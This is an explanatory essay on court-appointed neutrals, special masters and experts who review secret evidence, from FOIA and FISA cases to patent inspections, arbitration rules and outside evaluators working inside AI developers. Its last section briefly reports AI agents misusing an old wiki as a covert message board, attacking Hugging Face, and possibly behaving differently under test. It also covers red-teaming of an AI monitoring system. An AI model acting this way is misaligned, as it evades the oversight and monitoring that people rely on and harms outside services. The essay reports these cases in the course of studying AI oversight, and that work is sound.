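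This is a sensible way to divide the work when one side cannot see the evidence. Armstrong knew the public record well, Bass knew which kinds of secret were in dispute, and the Pentagon had to explain the difference between the two. The arrangement also let Armstrong take part instead of simply trusting Bass.

Bass's influence was limited, though. Oberdorfer still gave substantial weight to the military's judgment and thought the military had justified most of the secrecy. He declined to have Bass or the court supervise the next review because he saw no bad faith. Bass suggested that Oberdorfer also rule on specific deletions in four documents, but the government's explanations were too vague for that. The description of one document of more than 250 pages was only about seven pages long and did not explain each deletion. Oberdorfer ordered new explanations and denied both sides' motions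 for judgment, and the Pentagon agreed to go through all 2,000 documents again.

Bass had warned that his sample represented the legal issues and not the files as a whole. If the government had been wrong about 7 of the 28 documents, nobody could have concluded that it was wrong about a quarter of the 2,000. A random sample would have allowed a rough estimate of the error rate, so a court that wants to know how often an agency makes mistakes needs both kinds of sample.

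The last dispute was over Bass's bill of $46,214.19. The government argued that it was immune from paying, that any payment had to wait for a final judgment, that Armstrong had not really won, and that Bass charged too much. Oberdorfer (1992), in *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense*, rejected all four arguments. By then the government had released several key documents and was re-examining the others, which Oberdorfer attributed partly to Bass. But Armstrong had not won completely, and both sides had benefited from Bass's work, so each had to pay half.

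The whole job cost about $23 a document, cheap for skilled legal work. But Armstrong's half was $23,107.10, a large sum for a reporter whose newspaper had already found the case too expensive. Eleven years after the request, the government was still deciding what else to release.

### The usual deference to agencies

Courts rarely make appointments like Bass's. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 1*, a 2009 guide to the exemption for classified records, describes his as unprecedented. After the Supreme Court held that judges could not question a proper classification, Congress told them in 1974 to review cases under the exemption afresh. In practice, judges mostly rely on a sworn statement from the agency. Under the D.C. Circuit's decisions, an agency needs little more than a plausible claim that it classified the information correctly.

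Judges have given little or no weight to other people's views on the danger of disclosure, even when they knew the subject well. The Department of Justice lists cases in which courts rejected the opinions of a former admiral, a former CIA agent, and a former ambassador who had written some of the records. In 2009 a court refused to let a requester's lawyer take part in a private review, even though he had a clearance, because he had no "need to know" the information.

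This deference has a reasonable basis. A fact that looks harmless may reveal a source to someone who knows a second fact, and the agency is more likely than a judge to know both. But the same argument would apply to almost any outside expert, however well qualified, and the court would probably have rejected Bass's opinion on how dangerous a document was if he had offered one. He was more useful for pointing out missing signatures, unexplained deletions and facts already in print, because a judge can act on those without claiming to know more about national security than the military does.

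*Allen v. Department of Defense*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 1986, is closer to the normal pattern. Mark Allen, a researcher, wanted the CIA's records of its dealings with the congressional committee that had reinvestigated President Kennedy's assassination. The court had him pick 350 of the 5,000 documents the CIA had finished processing, and the CIA then wrote an explanation for each. Allen had to choose without knowing what was in the passages the CIA had withheld. He asked for a special master or a committee of historians to review them.

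The judge refused and ruled for the CIA on the sampled documents. An official with top-secret classification authority had explained in general terms why releasing such information would harm intelligence sources, and had given reasons for each document. The judge found these explanations detailed enough to leave nothing for a master to resolve. Oberdorfer might have reached the same result if he had relied on the Pentagon's explanations alone, since most of their gaps became apparent only when someone read the documents.

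Congress later gave the Kennedy files the kind of review Allen had wanted. A 1992 law created an independent board of five outsiders, including historians, with clearances and the power to order records released unless the president objected. The board could do more than any special master, but creating it required an act of Congress, which covered only one famous crime.

Threatening to appoint a master may still be useful. In 1992 a California federal court told the State Department that it would not hesitate to appoint one if the department failed to explain its secrecy properly. Judges can use Rule 706 in a similar way to make the parties' experts more careful. The threat involves no expense unless the agency fails to comply and the judge appoints a master.

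### Sorting the Mar-a-Lago documents

Raymond Dearie, the best-known special master appointed to review classified documents, had little chance to work on them. In August 2022 the FBI searched Donald Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago in Florida and took about 11,000 documents, plus roughly 100 with classification markings. Trump asked for a special master, and in September Judge Aileen Cannon appointed Dearie, a senior federal judge from Brooklyn who had served on the court that approves intelligence surveillance. She barred the government from using the documents in its criminal investigation until Dearie had finished.

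Dearie had to decide which papers were personal and which were privileged, meaning the investigators might not be entitled to read them. He was not supposed to assess how much harm disclosing a document could do. At his first hearing, he asked Trump's lawyers whether they had evidence that Trump had declassified the marked documents. They would not say, and he indicated that without such evidence he would accept the markings.

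The next day the Eleventh Circuit removed the documents marked classified from the review. It saw no evidence that they had been declassified and no reason Trump needed to see them. On December 1 it ended the special master's role in *Trump v. United States*, holding that Cannon had no power to interfere with a criminal investigation at that stage. The court reasoned that investigators would face constant delay if the subject of any search could demand such a review.

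This appointment differs from Bass's mainly in why the judge needed help. Oberdorfer had to decide his case and could not do so without someone to read the files. In Cannon's case, the review was itself the relief Trump wanted, and the Eleventh Circuit held that he was not entitled to it. Because Cannon lacked the authority to order the review, the neutral's clearance and experience could not justify it.

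### Outside advisers to the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court regularly needs neutral help with secret technical evidence. Its judges approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, nearly always after hearing only from the government, because telling the target would defeat the purpose. In those hearings, no opposing party can correct the government if it describes its technology badly.

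In 2011 the government admitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the National Security Agency's equipment for collecting messages from internet cables picked up whole bundles of messages, even when only one message in a bundle concerned a target. Judge John Bates found that the agency was therefore collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had substantially misdescribed a major collection program.

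In 2015 Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers, called *amici curiae* (friends of the court). They can be experts in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that inappropriate, and it may appoint one in any other case. Most of the advisers have been lawyers, but Ben Johnson, a founder of computer security companies, has advised the court on technology.

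An adviser needs a clearance, gets the government's application and any other material the judges consider relevant, and may see classified information only as far as national security permits. The government can also withhold privileged material. An adviser in 2010 who had read only the government's application would not have learned about the bundles, because that would have required asking the agency's engineers how the equipment behaved, or testing it. An adviser cannot appeal if the judge rejects the advice. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give the advisers a larger role and more access, but the bill did not become law.

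The advisers have influenced rulings on legal questions. In 2018 they argued that the FBI had to record which of its database searches were about Americans. The government said this would be a burden, but the judge agreed with the advisers, as did the appeals court for surveillance cases in 2019. The dispute was mainly about what the law required, though the answer depended partly on how the FBI's computer systems worked.

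The court appoints advisers in few of its cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven appointments of five people in 2024: Amy Jeffress, W. Kirby Mayo, David Kris, Marc Zwillinger and Steven Lane. It counts a person once for each matter, so the advisers worked on at most seven matters in a year when the court received 352 applications. The judges granted 267 orders as proposed, modified 72 and denied 15 in part, but did not reject any application entirely. These changes suggest that judges question the government even without an adviser, although most of the changes were probably to legal limits, such as how long the surveillance could last, and few to the description of the technology.

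Congress expanded the advisers' role in April 2024. Under Section 702 of the surveillance law, the court approves yearly certifications that cover categories of foreign targets abroad. Intelligence agencies then collect the targets' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The court must now appoint an adviser to help it review each certification, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court made no such finding in 2024.

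Even so, the advice has remained mostly legal. The court used advisers when it reviewed the 2025 certification, according to ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. It asked them to assess how the government's reading of the law in a separate certification on drug trafficking would affect the way the government carried out its procedures. This advice is useful, but it would not reveal that a filter was collecting the wrong messages.

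The future of these reviews is uncertain. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, and *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the lapse. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection has continued because the court approved a one-year certification in March. The government wants Congress to restore the law, while advocacy groups want Congress to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages. Unless Congress restores the law, the court will presumably have no new certifications for its advisers to examine after the current one expires.

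Outsiders find it hard to judge how well the advisers perform because they get little information, and get it late. The first version of the official figures for 2024 blacked out even the number of Section 702 certifications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts restored the number in June 2025 because the government no longer treated it as classified, according to the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. In *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, Baratta (2026) reported in September that the government was almost two weeks past the legal deadline for releasing one of the court's opinions.

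### Britain's technical panel

Britain has separated technical advice from legal argument. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 put a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, in charge of overseeing surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. It also requires the commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises the commissioner and ministers on how changing technology affects surveillance powers and on how to use those powers with less intrusion into privacy. Its first chair was Bernard Silverman, a statistician and former chief scientific adviser to the Home Office.

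Panel members have the same legal right as the commissioner to demand documents and information from the agencies. This puts them in a considerably stronger position than the American advisers, because a panel member who suspects that a description is incomplete can ask the agency for more. The panel can also raise a subject with the commissioner without waiting for a request. An American adviser normally joins a case only after the judges have noticed an issue to ask about, and judges who don't understand a system may not notice one.

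But the panel mostly deals with general questions about technology. It does not oppose the agencies in individual cases or defend the interests of the person under surveillance. A specialist who works with the same agencies for years may also start to share their assumptions, as a technical adviser in Waco might start to share the judge's. The American advisers are less likely to do this because Congress lists arguing for privacy and civil liberties among their duties.

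A court could use both a technical specialist to establish what the system does and a lawyer with a clearance to argue whether the law allows it. In a case like the one before Bates, the specialist would have had to come first, because nobody could argue about the domestic messages until someone had explained the bundles.

### Experts to judge the secret itself

In 1979 the government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from publishing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Warren had to decide how dangerous the article was. The government's scientists swore that it would help other countries build the bomb, while the magazine's scientists swore that the important ideas were already public.

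In United States v. Progressive, Judge Robert Warren was no better able than most judges to decide which side's physicists were right. He proposed that a panel of experts mediate and work out which technical passages, if any, the magazine should cut. The government was willing, but the magazine refused because it did not accept that the government could censor the article at all. In March 1979 Warren blocked publication, explaining that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

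The panel would have judged technical substance directly, which neither Bass nor Dearie was asked to do. Physicists could have estimated how much time the article would save a foreign weapons program, but they could not have settled whether saving a little time justified censoring the press. The magazine had good reason to worry that a technical panel would end up deciding that question too.

The panel might also have missed the most important evidence, because scientists who have worked with secrets for years may not know how much of their subject is publicly available. In May 1979 a researcher found a government report with detailed information about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, about the bomb's design. The government dropped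 the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. As with Armstrong's four volumes, outsiders without clearances showed what was already public.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case even if the other party loses because of it. The Supreme Court established the modern form of the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber. The Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report, and no judge read it. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no military secrets. In 2005 the Third Circuit refused to reopen the case, accepting that the Air Force could have believed in 1953 that details of the plane and its mission were sensitive. Congress has considered a more general role for experts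 with clearances in state secrets cases.

An aviation engineer with a clearance could have told the judge in *Reynolds* which pages revealed something about secret equipment and which were only about the engine. In 2008 and 2009, members of Congress introduced bills called the State Secrets Protection Act that would have let judges appoint a special master or other independent adviser with a clearance. The bills would also have generally required judges to examine the evidence behind a claim of secrecy. The 2009 House bill would also have required judges to weigh government experts' testimony as they would any other expert's. Neither chamber passed the bills.

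The instruction on weighing testimony might have mattered more than the power to appoint. Judges can already appoint masters and experts, but an expert has little effect if the judge must accept any plausible statement from the agency. But a judge who gave the expert and the agency equal weight would sometimes overrule the agency wrongly, and the damage from releasing a real secret cannot be undone. Before ruling, a judge could reduce that risk by letting the agency answer the expert in private, as Oberdorfer did when he invited the Pentagon to explain its deletions.

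The bills would also have left the executive branch in control of clearances. Bass was available because he had recently worked for the Justice Department, which was defending the Pentagon in the same lawsuit. For a secret weapon or surveillance system, nearly everyone with both the clearance and the technical knowledge will have worked for the agency or one of its contractors. A judge could look for someone from a different agency or a competing contractor, who would know the technology without having designed or approved the system in dispute.

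## Procedures abroad and in arbitration in which only the neutral sees the secret

American judges have mostly had to improvise when one side could not see the evidence. Some patent courts abroad have a standard procedure for this, because patent owners often suspect that a rival is using their invention in a factory or program they cannot inspect. A neutral expert inspects the factory or program, and the court then decides how much of the expert's report the patent owner may see. Two sets of arbitration rules also provide for a neutral with special access, and one set allows the neutral to keep the secret even from the arbitrators.

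### A surprise inspection in Düsseldorf

The best-known version comes from the German courts in Düsseldorf. A patent owner who can show that infringement is sufficiently likely asks the court to send an expert to examine the suspected machine, process or program. The Düsseldorf division of the Unified Patent Court, which most EU countries share, now follows similar steps. An order by the Unified Patent Court (2026) gives the dates for one inspection at a trade fair in Cologne:

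1. On October 30, 2025, the court ordered the inspection without first hearing the accused companies, and the inspection took place at their stand the same day.
2. On November 12, the expert delivered a detailed description of the product.
3. That day, the judge in charge of the case gave the accused companies' lawyer the full description and two weeks to say which parts were confidential. On the patent owner's side, only lawyers and patent attorneys could have access, and they had to keep the contents to themselves.
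4. Once the accused company has named its secrets, the court decides what the patent owner may read.

The patent owner's employees cannot attend such an inspection. Mondaq's *LD Düsseldorf, May 6, 2026, Order, UPC_CFI_1536/2026* describes another trade fair case, in which the court also barred the patent owner from using the results except in its main lawsuit against the same defendant. The judges thought the inspection would do the defendant very little harm, since it could go on selling the product. But a company could lose far more than a few days of trade if its secrets reached a competitor, so the limits on access matter more than their reasoning suggests.

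In *Bekaert v. Siltronic*, the Unified Patent Court (2025) set out a test for the last step, and it applied the same test in August 2026 (Unified Patent Court, 2026). The judges remove any confidential passage in the report that has no bearing on infringement. If a confidential passage is relevant, they decide case by case whether the patent owner may read it under a duty of secrecy or only a limited group may.

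Suppose an expert has inspected a program, and the report mentions a customer's bank details and a sorting routine that may copy the patented method. The bank details are removed from the report, but the lawsuit is about the routine, so the judges have to decide who can read about it.

Bekaert, which owned a patent on saw wire, had obtained an inspection of premises belonging to Siltronic and other companies. According to Osborne Clarke's *Bekaert v Siltronic & Anor*, the inspected companies wanted to keep prices, order quantities and information about the wire's properties out of the expert's report. Weiler's *LD Düsseldorf, November 19, 2025, Order Re Confidentiality, R. 262A RoP, UPC_CFI_539/2024* reports that the court removed the prices, quantities and bank details. These were easy to remove because they aren't needed to judge infringement, but the wire's properties are much harder to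 separate from the dispute. The expert had submitted the report in February 2025, so it took more than nine months to settle what Bekaert could read.

An inspected company has to ask for this protection. In Bardehle Pagenberg's *LD Düsseldorf, November 17, 2025, Order Re Inspection And Preserve Evidence, UPC_CFI_885/2025* (2025), the defendant named no trade secrets before the deadline, and the court gave the patent owner the whole report.

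### When the expert finds no infringement

German national courts have a stricter rule about who may read the expert's report. According to Kluwer Patent Blog's summary of a Düsseldorf Court of Appeal decision, if the accused company proves a legitimate interest in secrecy, the patent owner's access to the report depends on whether the inspection confirms infringement. If the expert finds infringement, judges who do not know the technology must hear the expert before they can disagree and withhold the report. The patent owner's lawyers may always tell their client whether the expert found infringement.

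This protects innocent companies well, since a rival cannot use a groundless accusation to learn their methods. But the patent owner cannot read the reports in which a mistake would hurt it most. Suppose 30 of 100 inspected products infringe, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The expert will clear 3 products wrongly and 63 correctly, and the patent owner will read none of those 66 reports. The expert will also wrongly find that 7 products infringe, but their makers can read the reports and object.

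The patent owner's lawyers can look for the three mistakes. Patent attorneys usually have a degree in science or engineering, so they can do this better than most lawyers. They still cannot ask their client's engineers, who know the invention best, whether a measurement makes sense.

Even a company that can read the report may have trouble correcting it. After the Cologne inspection, one of the accused companies, Inverquark, complained that the report did not describe its product properly and asked for a supplement. Mondaq's *UPC supplementing expert opinion after inspection not possible* reports that the judges refused. Although the court had commissioned the expert, the expert was not a "court expert" under the court's rules, so the parties had no right to comment on the report. The judges considered Inverquark sufficiently protected by its right to ask for a review of the inspection order.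 In the United States, either side could have questioned a court-appointed expert under oath.

The refusal is easier to defend if the report only preserves evidence for a later trial, where Inverquark could dispute it. But a patent owner may use the report to decide whether to sue, so an uncorrected mistake could cause or prevent a lawsuit.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan considered German-style inspections but at first shelved the idea because companies feared for their trade secrets. Managing IP's *Japan* describes their worry that someone might enter a factory on the pretext of collecting evidence and try to steal know-how. Parliament added inspections to the Patent Act in 2019, and they became available in 2020.

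A Japanese court can order an inspection only after the patent owner has sued. The inspection must be necessary to prove infringement, there must be reasonable grounds to suspect it, and the patent owner must be unable to get the evidence any other way. The court can also refuse if the inspection would take too long or burden the accused company too much. The accused company receives the report first and has two weeks to ask the court to withhold all or part of it from the patent owner.

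The judge must also hear the accused company before ordering the inspection. This is fairer than a surprise visit, but it gives a dishonest company time to change what the inspector will see. A company can replace a program in minutes, much faster than it could replace a production line.

Managing IP's headline asked whether the new system would be a sacred sword or a rusty one. There seem to be no published figures for Japan or Germany that would answer the question.

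Japanese judges can also review documents privately. Managing IP's *How is evidence collection and trade secret protection managed during litigation?* explains that they need the consent of the party that submitted the documents before showing them to technical advisers.

South Korea passed its own version in January 2026, which takes effect on February 20, 2028. It covers only lawsuits for damages over the misuse of technical data, typically by a large company that received the data from a smaller subcontractor. Chambers and Partners' *Korea's New K-Discovery System to Take Effect in Some Litigation Contexts* explains that courts could already order companies to produce documents, but had little power to make them comply when they claimed the documents contained trade secrets.

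The new law lets court-appointed experts enter the premises, question staff, copy documents and test equipment. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, at least one of the experts must be a lawyer, and the court can restrict a report that contains trade secrets to the parties' lawyers. A company that obstructs the inspection faces a fine of up to 100 million won (very roughly $70,000). A large company might be willing to pay that to hide what it did, so the more serious penalty is that the court may accept the other side's allegations as true.

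Korean judges will also be able to order a company to preserve evidence before anyone has sued, and anyone who deliberately destroys it can go to prison for up to seven years. But Shin & Kim point out that it is unclear whether an inspector may examine data on foreign servers that an overseas parent company controls. Much modern software runs on such servers, so an expert who inspects a company's premises in Korea may find little evidence there.

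Korean lawmakers have proposed the same kind of inspection for patent cases. The Asia Business Daily's *Jinwook Jung Proposes Introduction of Discovery System in Patent Infringement Lawsuits* covered one bill in August 2025, and Chambers and Partners reported that such bills were still pending in 2026. Korean patent attorneys object that only two of six patent bills protect confidential communications between lawyers and clients, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ACP Needed in the Patent Act as Well*. Without that protection, an inspector who can copy a company's files might also copy its lawyers' advice about the case.

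### Keeping the secret from the arbitrators

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private tribunal settle their dispute instead of a court. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has arbitration rules for disputes over patents, software and similar property. Article 54 of the rules allows a tribunal to appoint a "confidentiality advisor" in exceptional circumstances. The advisor decides whether information is secret enough to need special protection and who may see it.

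The tribunal can then also appoint the adviser as an expert to report "on specific issues designated by the Tribunal without disclosing the confidential information". Neither the other party nor the tribunal sees the secret. For example, the adviser could tell the tribunal whether a company's program uses a certain compression method without revealing the code.

*Commentary on WIPO Arbitration Rules* (Landolt and García, 2017) quotes two reasons for having an adviser from Jan Paulsson, who helped draft the original 1994 rules. The arbitrators may not understand the technology well enough to judge a claim of secrecy. A party may also fear that an arbitrator chosen by its opponent will leak the secret. This fear is more realistic in arbitration than in court, because each party often appoints one of three arbitrators.

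Landolt and García advise tribunals to be cautious because the parties have chosen the arbitrators personally to decide the dispute, so letting an adviser make part of the decision may be improper delegation. They recommend getting every party's written consent first. The delegation concern resembles the objection to Microsoft's special master, but arbitrators who never see the evidence cannot check the adviser's work, whereas a judge can in principle redo a master's.

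As of 2017, no WIPO tribunal had used the power to have an adviser report on secret evidence. Landolt and García suggest that parties may have found it easier to show the material to each other's outside lawyers and experts, and perhaps to one representative of the other company. The rule therefore shows that lawyers can draft such an arrangement, but not how it works in practice.

The International Bar Association (IBA), a lawyers' organization, followed WIPO's example with a more modest rule. Under Article 3.8 of the *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), when a party objects to handing over a document and nobody can judge the objection without reading it, the tribunal may appoint an independent expert, "bound to confidentiality", to read it and report on the objection. According to the IBA's commentary on the rules (2021), arbitrators should usually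 avoid reading the document themselves because they could not forget it if they upheld the objection. The arbitrators still rule on the objection, and they may read the document if an expert would cost too much or take too long.

If the tribunal upholds the objection, the document goes back to its owner and is not used in the case. Otherwise, the other party can read it. The IBA's expert therefore helps decide whether a document becomes evidence, much as Bass helped a judge with the Pentagon's files. WIPO's adviser can supply a finding that decides the dispute while the evidence for it stays hidden.

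| Procedure | Who may see the secret besides its owner and the neutral | What the other party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Patent Court, Düsseldorf | The judges and the patent owner's lawyers | The report without irrelevant secrets; relevant ones case by case |
| Japan | The judges, and others if the court allows it | The report, minus anything the court withholds |
| South Korea, from 2028 | The judges and the parties' lawyers | The report, unless the court limits it to lawyers |
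| WIPO adviser who reports as an expert | Possibly nobody | The adviser's answers |
| IBA expert | Nobody, if the tribunal upholds the objection | The document, if the tribunal rejects the objection |

### What the excluded party can still contest

A party that cannot see the secret can still influence what the neutral looks for, because WIPO tribunals must consider the parties' comments when they write an expert's instructions. If an expert is told to determine whether a program contains copied code, the expert may honestly answer "no" even if the developers rewrote every line but kept the design, as Altai's programmers were accused of doing. The other party can notice this gap in the instructions without reading any code.

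A party that cannot see the secret can also criticize the expert's method, as long as the report describes it. Suppose a patent covers heating a chemical above 200 degrees, and the expert measured the temperature once, for an hour. The patent owner can argue that an hour is too short without knowing the reading. But if the report omits where the expert placed the thermometer, the patent owner cannot point out that it was in the wrong chamber.

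The expert's independence is probably the easiest thing for a party who cannot see the secret to challenge, because past jobs and business ties are rarely part of it. Under the Unified Patent Court's decision in *Topsoe v SYPOX* (2026), the test is whether a knowledgeable and reasonable observer would think that something other than duty is likely to influence the expert. Neither a flawed report nor a lack of expertise establishes bias. Otherwise, a disappointed party could turn any technical disagreement into an accusation of bias. But the rule is hard on a party that can prove the expert incompetent and has no right to comment on the report.

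The excluded party cannot tell whether the expert misread a passage or overlooked a file. It also cannot argue effectively that a passage the judges removed as irrelevant was relevant. WIPO's rules let a party question the tribunal's expert at a hearing and bring its own experts, but these rights may be worth little when the tribunal's expert is an adviser who has promised to keep the secret, and so cannot answer the questions that matter most. The tribunal can reject the adviser's opinion, but it has only the adviser's account of the evidence to judge it by.

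Defenders of these procedures can fairly reply that without them the excluded party would often have no evidence to put before a court, so a right to examine all the evidence would be of little use to it. A patent owner has to prove infringement, and without an inspection it may lose because the proof is in a rival's factory. The Korean reform is meant to help small companies in that position.

That is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for excluding everyone except the neutral. The Düsseldorf procedure protects secrets from competitors while still letting the patent owner's lawyers read the report, and those lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. The IBA's rules start from the principle that each party is entitled to know the evidence its opponents rely on, and WIPO's arrangement departs from that principle much further than the Düsseldorf procedure does. WIPO's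 arrangement is easiest to justify when both parties have agreed to it and even a lawyer's access would be too risky.

When nobody on the other side can see the secret, that side could still write tests for the neutral to run. For example, the owner of a compression patent could supply files that the patented method would shrink in an unusual way, and the neutral could report how the secret program handled them. The program's owner should not see the files beforehand, because it could then prepare a version that behaves differently.

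## Outside evaluators with access to frontier AI developers

Since 2023, frontier developers have let outside specialists test some models before release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Like a court-appointed neutral who reads secret code, these evaluators examine material the public cannot see and report on it, though no court appointed them.

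### What developers keep secret

The secret evidence includes unreleased models that a company uses internally, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), internal test results, training records, logs of incidents in which a model misbehaved, and security details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding such material: some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

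Developers have good reasons to keep some technical evidence secret. A description of a gap in a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to exploit it, and a training method could save a rival months of work. But incident logs can also be embarrassing. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months without disclosing it.

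Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model may do harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which a test of the model alone does not measure. And a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

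### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October the company announced that it had begun doing so with a team from METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

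METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

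### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November the company announced agreements with four organizations, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
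- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success).
- Goodfire is analyzing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

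| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| What the evaluator sees | Internal tools, data and documents, and interviews with staff | Selected models, training records and test results, depending on the task |
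| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may ask for redactions and for time before publication |
| May the evaluator publish an adverse finding? | Yes, and METR has done so | Generally yes, but Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models |

The restriction on Transluce matters because Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that model deceives its users, Transluce can tell the company and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

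The rules about employees are also strict. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the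 relationships over time.

A company has legitimate reasons to keep an employee's chance remark from being published as fact, since the employee may be wrong. But employees are often the only people who know what to look for. In the New Jersey breath tester case, two software firms read the code and missed an adjustment that the programmer then revealed. An engineer at OpenAI might hesitate to point out something similar if the company had to be told first.

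### What access let evaluators find

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish criticism of the company that gave it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the evidence in the report supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

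An evaluator can usefully say that a developer is probably right but has not proved its claim, just as a court's expert can tell a judge the same about a party. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of the report's problems.

A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities.

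The most extensive assessment so far examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

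The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

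The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

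### What evaluators could not pass on

METR could publish its main conclusions about the pace of Anthropic's research but little of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers.

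METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but it does not help them interpret the missing evidence. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell whether a second specialist would have read it differently.

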